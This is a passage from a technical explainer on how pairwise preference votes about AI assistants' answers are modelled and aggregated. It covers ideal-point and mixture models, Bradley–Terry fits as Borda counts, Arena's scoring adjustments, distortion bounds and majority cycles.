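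utility = −(length of the answer − length the user wants)²

Coombs's theory is called "unfolding". If the answers are marked by length along a strip of paper, and the strip is folded at the length Ana wants, reading outwards from the fold gives the answers in her order of preference. The analyst starts with many users' orders and works backwards to the flat strip. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models.

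Suppose two answers have lengths of 1 and 3, and one user wants a length of 1.5 while another wants 2.5. For each user, the Bradley–Terry curve converts the difference in the answers' utilities, rather than their scores, into the probability that the user prefers one answer to the other.

| Length the user wants | Utility of the short answer | Utility of the long answer | Difference | Probability of choosing the short answer |
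|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −2 | 0.12 |

The two probabilities average to 0.5, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to both users' votes would give the answers equal scores.

Adding an answer of length 2 doesn't reveal that the users disagree. It is equally far from both users' ideals, so each user is indifferent between it and one of the other two answers, and prefers it to the other with probability 0.88. In the pooled votes, it beats both the short and the long answer 69% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores of 0.8 for this answer and 0 for the other two reproduce all three pooled results exactly, so even a perfect fit to pooled votes isn't evidence that users share one standard.

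An ideal-point model of answer length can be written as a multidimensional model. If an answer's value to a user is −(length − ideal)², multiplying out the square gives −length² + 2 × ideal × length − ideal². The last term is the same for every answer, so it never affects the user's choice. The rest is a weighted sum of length and squared length, in which the weight on squared length is the same for all users, while the weight on length varies by user.

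The model needs answers on both sides of each user's ideal. A choice between lengths 1 and 3 only suggests whether the user's ideal is above or below the midpoint of 2, and pairs with other midpoints narrow it down. If every answer is longer than anyone wants, all users will prefer the shorter one of each pair, and the model can distinguish a user who wants length 1 from one who wants length 0.5 only by relying on the assumed shape of the curve. The model is also wrong when too much and too little aren't equally bad. For example, a user may not mind skimming an extra paragraph but be unable to use an answer that leaves out a step.

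### Groups with their own orderings

A mixture model makes no assumption about attributes. It divides users into hidden groups and gives each group its own Bradley–Terry scores:

P(a beats b) = sum over groups of [group's share × 1 / (1 + exp(−(group's score for a − group's score for b)))]

Suppose 60% of users score the short answer two points higher than the long one, and the other 40% score the long one two points higher. The short answer then wins with probability 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.58.

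Comparisons suit such models because severity drops out of them. Ana and Ben give different ratings but would make the same choices.

This flexibility requires a full set of scores for every group. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that an algorithm can still work with only a few comparisons from each user, because it first finds users of the same type and then pools their comparisons. Mixtures mislead when there are no real groups. If users' ideal lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 3, a mixture may still divide the users into "short" and "long" groups, although users just either side of the dividing line want almost the same length.

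Even if each user ranks answers consistently, their combined preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers, from best to worst, as short–medium–long, medium–long–short and long–short–medium. Two thirds of users then prefer short to medium, two thirds medium to long, and two thirds long to short. Stanford AIMS Lab treats such a cycle as a sign that no single strength number can rank all the competitors. But a lack of cycles is weak evidence that users share an ordering, because a disagreement like Ana and Cleo's produces a tie rather than a cycle.

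### Testing for one shared answer key

Before fitting a model with several groups of users, an analyst can test whether one group is enough. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced to anthropology in 1986, provides a test of whether a group's answers could come from a single shared answer key, even if the researcher doesn't know the key.

In the version for yes-or-no questions, each person knows the shared answer with some probability, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise. If each has a competence of 0.8, both know the answer with probability 0.64, so they agree on 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82 of the questions. Doubling this rate of agreement and subtracting 1 removes the effect of guessing and gives 0.64, the product of their competences.

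If one answer key fits everybody, the corrected agreement between any two people should equal the product of their competences. Analysts check this with factor analysis, which breaks the table of agreements into separate patterns and gives the size of each as an eigenvalue. By a common rule of thumb, the largest eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody should have a negative competence.

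Suppose the four users answer many questions of the form "is the short answer better?". Ana and Ben match on 82% of them, as do Cleo and Dev, but every other pair matches on only 18%. Corrected agreement is 0.64 within each camp and −0.64 between the camps. A single pattern accounts for the whole table, so the users easily pass the eigenvalue test. They fail the second test because Cleo and Dev have competences of −0.8. (The signs are arbitrary, so Ana and Ben could have the negative ones instead.) The negative competences arise because the two camps follow opposite answer keys, not because anyone is incompetent.

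The choice of questions can hide such a split. Suppose three quarters of the questions ask users to compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and every pair of users agrees on 82% of those. Corrected agreement between the camps rises to 0.75 × 0.64 − 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32. The two largest eigenvalues are then 1.92 and 0.64, a ratio of exactly three, and all competences are positive. The group barely passes the test, although the two camps disagree about length as much as before. Running the test separately for accuracy, length and any other criterion is therefore safer.

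### Fits to people's judgements, and to language models'

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, used a multidimensional item response model to cluster annotators by perspective. Ten annotators each labelled the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.389. In the model, every comment has a separate racism score for each group, and every annotator belongs to one group:

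P("racist") = Φ(discrimination × comment's score in the annotator's group − annotator's threshold)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic curve. "Nonparametric" means that the researchers didn't fix the number of groups in advance. The model found two groups, one of six annotators and one of four. The groups' scores had a correlation of 0.60, and the comments they disagreed on contained more political language.

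The thresholds let the model separate an annotator's strictness from their perspective. Two annotators in the larger group had the same discrimination, 1.47, but thresholds of 2.03 and 0.03. For a comment one standard deviation above average on their group's scale, the model predicts that they would answer "racist" with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.93. It places them in the same group even though one uses the label much more readily than the other.

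Cucco and colleagues conclude that a single scale can't capture the annotators' behaviour. Their model could have returned one group, so finding two is some evidence for this. But they compare correlated and uncorrelated versions of the scores, and don't report a comparison between two scales and one. They also had only ten annotators, from similar backgrounds, so it is unclear whether another ten would divide in the same way.

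In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied the choices of language models, not users. They repeatedly asked seven models to choose between two jokes, two people to sacrifice in a car accident, two cities by population or two isotopes by half-life. The models' choices formed more cycles and other inconsistencies than a single noisy ordering could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

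The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, allowing for random choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices for pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

Some of these orderings are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Cities have a correct order by population, so these differences can't come from different values.

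Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to votes from the Moral Machine, a public experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the votes, one that protects law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. But the researchers pooled the votes without tracking who cast each one, so these are shares of votes, not of people. The same person might follow one ordering in one dilemma and another in the next.

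A closer match for assistants' answers is PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment", which predicts people's choices between texts or images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, combine ideal points with something like groups:

1. A language model converts each request and answer into a list of numbers.
2. A network that all users share maps these numbers to a space in which distance should reflect how people compare answers.
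3. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points, with weights that can't be negative and add up to 1.
4. The user will probably choose the answer nearer to their ideal point.

A second version of PAL replaces distance with a weighted sum and lets a user's weights change with the request. Both versions can represent users between the prototypes but not beyond them. If the prototypes stand for lengths of 1.5 and 2.5, the model can get no closer than 2.5 to a user who wants 4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

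On summaries of Reddit posts, PAL with two prototypes correctly predicted 92.8% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a model that assumed one shared preference. The preferences in this dataset were artificial, with a majority group that always preferred longer summaries and a minority that always preferred shorter ones. The result shows that PAL can recover two groups built into the data, but it doesn't show that real raters form two groups.

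The earlier version, *PAL* by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), includes a more realistic test, on comparisons of summaries that identified the worker who made each comparison. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so the extra prototypes added almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to strict rubrics and close monitoring of workers, which leave little room for taste. This is plausible, since detailed guidelines also raised agreement sharply in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But guessing would be 50% accurate, so a model with 59% accuracy may instead have been too weak to detect differences between workers. A much larger rival model, which learned an adjustment for each worker, did only slightly better, with 61.7% accuracy for workers it had learned about and 60.7% for new ones.

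None of these studies establishes that a model with several groups predicts people's comparisons of assistants' answers better than a model with one group. The large gains come from artificial preferences, and the results on human preferences either lack that comparison or show almost no gain.

### Why one vote per user is not enough

Suppose many users each compare a short and a long answer once, and the votes split evenly. Very different populations can produce this same split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes of this kind reveal only the users' average leaning, no matter how many votes are collected.

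| Population | Two different users disagree | One user disagrees with their own earlier vote | Users choose "tie" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose short, half always choose long | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but everyone must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The two ideal-point users above, in equal numbers | 50% | 21% | 0% |

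As with ratings, repeated votes separate stable differences between users from random choice, and a tie button identifies users who have no preference. If votes count as +1 and −1, the gap between the first two percentages equals half the variance in users' stable leanings. For the ideal-point users, the gap is 29 percentage points. The proof assumes that only the user's taste links the two votes. A user who remembers the first vote and repeats it to seem consistent will appear to have a stronger preference than they do.

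Asking the same user about a different request avoids most of this problem. If the new pair also has lengths of 1 and 3, the ideal-point users choose the same length both times with probability 0.79, while coin-tossers do so half the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't use anonymous votes to recover how much preferences vary, but that linking two comparisons by the same person makes an estimate possible.

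If each user votes only once, any result that several groups could produce could also come from identical users who each choose at random with the right probabilities. A mixture model may still find groups in such data, as one did in the Moral Machine votes. But the evidence for those groups depends on assuming that votes within each group follow a Bradley–Terry curve, because one vote per user can't show whether individuals choose consistently.

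Real datasets often contain few votes per user. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 votes average fewer than three per user, as Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They calculate how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank models by users' average utility when one user's tastes reveal nothing about another's. If an analyst estimates each user's utilities in the obvious way and averages them, halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed per user and task. With better methods, halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. These results assume the analyst already knows how noisy users' choices are.

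Assuming that users' preferences share some structure further reduces the number of comparisons each user must make. *One for All* (2022) works out how many comparisons each user must make, and how varied the options must be, to recover everyone's ideal point and a common measure of distance. Chen and colleagues prove that in a simple version of PAL, once there are enough users, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes, not with how many numbers represent an answer.

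### Choosing the number of groups

Adding groups never worsens a model's best fit to its training data, so fit alone can't determine how many groups to use. One solution is to try different numbers of groups and keep the number that best predicts comparisons left out of the training data. Chen et al. choose the number of prototypes this way. Cucco et al. and Chawla et al. instead use a Dirichlet process, a prior that favours a few large groups but always leaves some probability for a new one.

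The second method still depends on the prior and on the assumed shape of each group's preferences. Chawla and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data and found that it recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. They also applied it to several language models' choices about city populations and jokes, and it found the equivalent of two to five orderings in each model. These counts mean little, however, because the mixture predicted left-out choices hardly better than a single ordering did.

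Held-out prediction is the fair test of the groups because groups that only fit chance patterns won't help predict new choices. The analyst hides some of each user's comparisons, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the hidden ones. Each user needs some comparisons in both parts, since the model can't place a user in a group without some of that user's comparisons to fit.

For the two ideal-point users, a model with one ordering correctly predicts half of the choices between the short and long answers, and the true model predicts 88%. No model can do better, because the users choose their less preferred answer 12% of the time. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that people pick their usual side about four times out of five, which would limit even a perfect model of their tastes to about 80%. An analyst should therefore compare a model's accuracy with that of a one-group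 model and with the highest accuracy that users' consistency allows, not with 100%. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) suggests that low accuracy may hint at several types of user, but it can also occur because users are inconsistent.

Groups can also pass the test without differing in taste, because raters who share a false belief are just as predictable.

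## What a single score computes when preferences differ

Most leaderboards pool comparisons from all users and fit one Bradley–Terry score per model. Developers who train assistants on human feedback usually do the same for individual answers, using a reward model, a program that learns to predict each answer's score. The scores recover the users' ordering if they all share one. When users disagree, the fit still produces a ranking, which follows a particular voting rule even if nobody chose that rule.

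### The fit ranks options by their average wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average rate of winning against the other options. They applied this result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The central equation is older than language models, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it back to Zermelo.

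Suppose 60% of users rank three answers, from best to worst, as short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short. Everyone always votes for the answer they rank higher. The fitted scores are 1.55 for the medium answer, 1.24 for the short one and 0 for the long one.

| Pair | Actual wins for the first answer | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short against medium | 60% | 42% |
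| Short against long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium against long | 100% | 82% |

The predicted win rate for every pair of answers is wrong, but each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual average. The short answer wins 60% of the time against each rival, and its predicted rates of 42% and 78% also average 60%. The medium answer wins 40% of the time against one rival and 100% against the other, which averages 70%, the same as its predicted average.

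The proof shows that this always happens:

1. The analyst looks for the scores that make the votes most probable. At the best fit, moving one option's score slightly up or down brings no improvement.
2. The effect of such a move is proportional to the gap between the option's predicted and actual average win rates. At the best fit, the gap must therefore be zero for every option.
3. An option's predicted average is the mean of its Bradley–Terry chances of beating each rival, counting the option itself as a rival with which it ties. This mean rises with the option's score along one curve, the same for every option.
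4. A higher average win rate therefore always goes with a higher score.

In the example, the medium answer ranks first, although 60% of users prefer the short answer to either of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and repeat the classic criticism that it rewards bland options.

They also point out that developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting, to remove noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests an option wins. The short answer wins both of its contests, so this step would move it from second place to first.

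Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also gain by voting insincerely. If the users who like short answers pretended to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the short answer would win.

### The choice of rivals affects the ranking

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the options, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. It also applies to fits that penalise extreme scores.

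Leaderboards with enough votes nearly meet the first and third conditions because they fit a separate score for each model. Reward models don't, because a single network scores every answer, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

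The condition about pairs matters because an option's average depends on which other options it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, the second answer has the highest score. At 4%, the first answer does, even though no user's preferences have changed. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the scores are already calculated for unlimited data.

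Near-copies have a similar effect. If the set in the earlier example contains four versions of the medium answer, each version ties with the other three, so its average falls to 58% and the short answer takes first place with 60%. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so this is a realistic problem for reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

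### How Arena computes its scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still used Bradley–Terry scores in late 2026. Arena's *FAQ* gives three reasons: the model is well proven for comparisons, quick to compute, and easy to extend. The public leaderboard has extended the basic model in several ways.

Arena typically samples public models uniformly but may show new and leading ones more often, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. To counter uneven sampling, Arena has since July 2025 weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often such comparisons appear when it fits the scores, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets.

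If users share one ordering, the weighting is correct in the ordinary statistical sense. If they don't, the weights bring the fit closer to the uniform sampling of pairs that the theorem assumes, but the scores still depend on which models are on the list. For example, adding ten similar models from one developer would change the set of models that every other model is compared with.

The fit also includes terms for factors other than the models. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, uses them for "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. When Arena introduced style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons.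 It found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias.

With style terms included, each model's predicted wins still match its actual weighted wins, but the predictions depend on style as well as scores. Two models with the same average wins can therefore get different scores, and the ranking is no longer exactly a Borda count.

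Style control also assumes that length affects all votes in the same way. In the running example, Ana and Ben vote for the short correct answer and Cleo and Dev vote for the long one, so the estimated effect of length is zero and style control corrects nothing. The method removes the effect of users' average taste, but not the differences between users.

Arena also filters the votes. It removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, thins out very common prompts, and since September 2025 has dropped users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. The last filter is meant to remove people who vote arbitrarily. Depending on the statistical test, it may also remove people with unusual but consistent tastes.

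Arena now shows a plain rank and a "rank spread" beside each score. The spread gives the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. It measures uncertainty from the limited number of votes, so it will shrink as votes accumulate, no matter how much voters disagree.

### Votes don't show how much users gain or lose

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 20% lose 10 units. If everyone votes for the answer that benefits them more, A wins 80% of comparisons, and its score is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than B's. But giving everyone A instead of B changes the average benefit by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 units.

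Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' votes makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money.

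A vote shows which option a user prefers but not by how much. If the 20% lost only 0.1 units each, they would still vote the same way, but switching to A would raise the average benefit by 0.78 units.

Votes carry some information about the strength of a preference if people choose less consistently when the options are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under that model, a user who gains 1 unit from A votes for it 73% of the time. But the voting rate levels off quickly as the difference grows. A user who loses 10 units votes for A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one who loses 20 units practically never does, so no realistic number of votes would distinguish them. Pooling votes across users loses still more information, since different populations can produce the same win rate.

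Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the ranking favours a compromise for this reason. Three equally common types of user rate short, medium and long summaries.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons. The margin is tiny, but a method that picks the top-scoring answer would still pick the medium summary.

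Borda count and average utility also gave different winners for a Pew Research Center survey question, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The four options ranged from very likely to not at all likely. Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to different options also changed the Borda winner. The researchers who compared the rankings selected this question and used a choice model to estimate the utilities from the groups' answers, so the result shows that the two rankings can differ on real opinions, not that they usually do.

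Collecting more information from raters helps. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings with least-squares regression recovers the average utility even when raters differ, provided the ratings accurately reflect their utilities. Halpern and colleagues suggest recording how long people take to choose, which can indicate how close the options seem to them. These methods still leave a problem that more data can't solve.

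### Adding up different people's gains

The average of −1.2 is based on the assumption that one user's unit of utility equals another's. Users' choices cannot establish this, because multiplying all of one user's utilities by ten leaves that user's preferences unchanged, including preferences between gambles. It does, however, give that user ten times the influence on the average.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose every user's choices between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and so do society's. Suppose also that society treats users symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every user is. Then society must rank options by the sum of users' utilities. This is a strong argument for adding utilities over alternatives such as looking only at the worst-off user. But treating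 users symmetrically requires a common unit of utility, which the theorem doesn't supply. The theorem also concerns gambles, whereas the paper's utilities are for certain outcomes, as it acknowledges in a footnote.

Researchers who use Bradley–Terry models usually derive the common unit of utility from how inconsistently users choose. They assume that a given difference in utility makes every user equally likely to pick the option they prefer, so one unit is the difference at which any user would pick it 73% of the time. But people differ in how carefully they vote, so this method would overstate a careful user's mild preference and understate a distracted user's strong one.

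Goals other than the average need even more information. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the two groups' utilities, known as Nash welfare, favours the first answer by 2 × 2 = 4 to 3 × 1 = 3. If both answers were worth 10 more to the half who value the second answer at 1, nobody's choices would change, but the products would become 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, reversing the order. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem when choices reveal only differences in utility. They take equal weights as the natural choice because any others would need a justification.

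### How large the loss can be

If the aim is the highest average utility, we can ask how much a ranking based on comparisons might sacrifice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer with a measure from the theory of voting:

distortion = highest average utility available / average utility of what the rule selects

Distortion is calculated for the worst possible population, assuming unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best option, while 2.5 means that in the worst case users get only 40% of the utility they could have had.

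Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user picks one option over another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × difference in utility)), where β is the sharpness of users' preferences. At a sharpness of 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

If each user supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)) when there are many options. At a sharpness of 5, this is 2.5 × 1.0136 ≈ 2.53. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population whose votes contain no clue to the best option. Here is a version with numbers:

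1. There are many answers, one of which is special. For 4.8% of users, the special answer is worth 1 and the others nothing. For everyone else, the special answer is worth nothing and the others are worth 0.02 each.
2. The first group picks the special answer 99.3% of the time, 49.3 percentage points above an even split. The second group picks it 47.5% of the time, 2.5 points below.
3. Weighted by the groups' sizes, these effects cancel, so the special answer wins exactly half its comparisons. So does every other answer.
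4. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048 and the others have 0.019, a ratio of 2.53. No rule can do better than guess which one is special.

The loss occurs because the curve flattens. The first group's stake is 50 times the second's, but its votes shift only 20 times as far from an even split.

The maximal lotteries rule, which Peter Fishburn described in 1984, achieves this minimum. It selects an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it more than half the time. If one option beats every other by a majority, as the short answer did in the first example, the rule always selects it. Borda count has a higher worst case at every sharpness, but never more than the square of the minimum.

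| Sharpness | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum distortion, achieved by maximal lotteries | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people become more consistent, because a consistent voter's choices don't show whether a preference is strong or slight. Asking each user for several comparisons could help, but the minimum loss still applies to any rule that rarely selects an option that would lose a majority vote against every other option. Borda count and maximal lotteries are both such rules.

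Gölz and colleagues apply the results to Chatbot Arena, where the top model could in theory be several times less useful on average than another model on the list. They also warn that oversampling new and leading models could make this gap much larger. The weights that Arena introduced in July 2025 should reduce the effect of oversampling, but not the gap that could exist without it.

These are worst cases that require unlikely populations. In the example above, more than 95% of users get almost nothing from any answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, applied a method based on maximal lotteries, and used ratings they had set aside to measure how satisfied people would be. Even in the worst-off group, the average distortion was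 only 1.28, and a method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced it to 1.08. Four coffees don't represent assistants' answers well, and ratings measure utility imperfectly, but losses of this size seem more plausible than a factor of 2.5 or 6.

Developers usually limit how far training can move an assistant from the model they started with. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that under such a limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with sharpness. The proof uses a lopsided dataset in which almost every comparison includes one particular answer. The starting model hardly ever gives that answer, and the limit prevents it from learning to. The scores of the two remaining answers then depend on how each does against an answer that users will almost never see.

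In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch, not from disagreement among users. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The reply analyses a version of training that caps extreme scores. In a typical case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to the sharpness times a measure of how far the answers shown to raters differ from those the starting model would give. When the two match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the minimum any method can achieve.

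The reply largely answers the claim that standard training breaks down when users disagree, and it advises developers to collect comparisons of answers that their own model would produce. The minimum still applies, so even well-matched data can't show how strongly users prefer one answer to another if the votes don't record it.

### Majorities that form a cycle

The three equal groups in the previous section had majority preferences that formed a cycle. The effect on scores is clearer with unequal groups.

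| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short | Medium | Long |
| 35% | Medium | Long | Short |
| 25% | Long | Short | Medium |

Here 65% of users prefer the short answer to the medium one, 75% prefer the medium answer to the long one, and 60% prefer the long answer to the short one. Whichever answer an assistant gives, a majority would prefer a different one. The average win rates are 55% for medium, 52.5% for short and 42.5% for long, so the Bradley–Terry scores put the medium answer first, although 65% of users prefer the short one to it. Maximal lotteries would give the short answer 50% of the time, the long one 30% and the medium one 20%, which preserves some of the disagreement that a ranking hides.

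Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also prove that a cycle becomes nearly certain as answers are added, because the chance of having none shrinks exponentially. This result assumes at least three raters, each of whom ranks all the answers independently, and a model in which every possible ranking keeps some probability. The chance that one answer beats every other by a majority shrinks more slowly, and with three raters it is roughly proportional to 1/√(number of answers).

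The chance of a cycle depends mostly on the assumptions. With three answers and three raters who each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) form a cycle. With thousands of answers, there are so many triples that a cycle somewhere is hard to avoid, but it may involve only answers that no assistant would give.

Real preferences are also less varied than the model assumes. If users disagree only about length, and each prefers the answer closer to their own ideal, majorities can't form a cycle. For any two answers, users whose ideal length is below the midpoint vote for the shorter one and the rest vote for the longer one. The user with the median ideal is always in the majority, so the majority's ranking matches that user's. The cycle in the table requires a group that ranks medium below both short and long, which makes sense only if something besides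 length matters to them.

Researchers have largely not tested whether real users' comparisons of assistants form cycles. Liu and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations, and Chawla and colleagues observed cycles in language models' choices rather than people's. Testing people would require many votes on at least three answers to the same request, but most datasets contain separate pairs, and Arena's visitors write their own prompts. An analyst could look for cycles among models instead of answers, but would have to account for cycles that arise by chance. If three models are equally good and each pair's votes are independent, the three observed majorities have eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles. A cycle would therefore appear a quarter of the time even if users didn't disagree about values.

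### When one score is enough

A single score has practical advantages. A leaderboard can use one vote from each visitor without knowing anything about them. If it scored ten groups of users separately, each score would rest on roughly a tenth of the votes, and its operators would have to find out which group each voter belonged to. Developers and buyers can also use a single score to compare any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs that voters have never compared directly. It also helps a company that has to choose one default model for all its users, even when their preferences differ.

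A single score is also sound where users agree. If everyone has the same utilities and pairs are sampled uniformly, Borda count, majority preference and average utility rank the options in the same order. Agreement doesn't have to be perfect. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss from a method based on maximal lotteries nearly disappears when one option gives almost everyone nearly as much utility as their favourite. Halpern and colleagues note that training on one score has worked well for tasks on which raters largely agree.

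Users are most likely to agree in this way about accuracy. In the running example, the wrong answer has a Borda count of 0 and would stay last however the users were weighted. Shirali and colleagues add that a single standard may be better even where people differ, if a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

The two correct answers are a harder case. Each wins 75% of its comparisons, and a developer who picks either one as the default for everybody will give two of the four users the answer they like less.

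## How much rankings change from one group of users to another

A leaderboard ranks models on thousands of answers, so users who disagree about individual answers will rank two models differently only if one model gives the kind of answer they disagree about more often than the other. Suppose Ana prefers short answers and Cleo prefers long ones, and two models answer 100 questions correctly. On each question, one model's answer is short and the other's is long, so Ana and Cleo pick opposite winners every time. If the first model gives the short answer 50 times, it wins 50 comparisons with each user, and both users rank the models equally. If it gives the short answer 60 times, it wins 60 comparisons with Ana and 40 with Cleo, so Ana ranks it first and Cleo ranks it second.

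Published estimates of how much rankings change between users range from not at all to almost completely. Much of this variation comes from differences in how many votes each study had and whether its users judged the same answers.

### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the judgments of crowdworkers and screened experts in MultiPref, a dataset in which two people from each group judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, leaving no majority expert verdict, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting "tie" as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. But the six models ranked in the same order whether Jha calculated their win rates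 from the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'.

A second dataset, of 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, gave the same result. The people who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited named opposite winners 8.5% of the time, but both groups' choices produced the same ranking of six models.

The 9.2% figure depends on how the analyst treats split pools. Counting every split pool as a tie lowers it to 2.5%, but only because the same 265 or so comparisons are divided by all 10,461 instead of 2,885. Always breaking ties in favour of the first answer raises it to 29.8%.

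The figure also doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose 80% of both groups prefer answer A. Any two raters then both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers agree with each other, the pairs choose different answers 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² ≈ 11% of the time. Two groups with the same preferences could therefore produce more reversals than Jha found. A fairer test would use the comparisons on which two of the four raters chose A and two chose B. If experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences, the two experts would agree in a third of these cases. Jha doesn't report this share.

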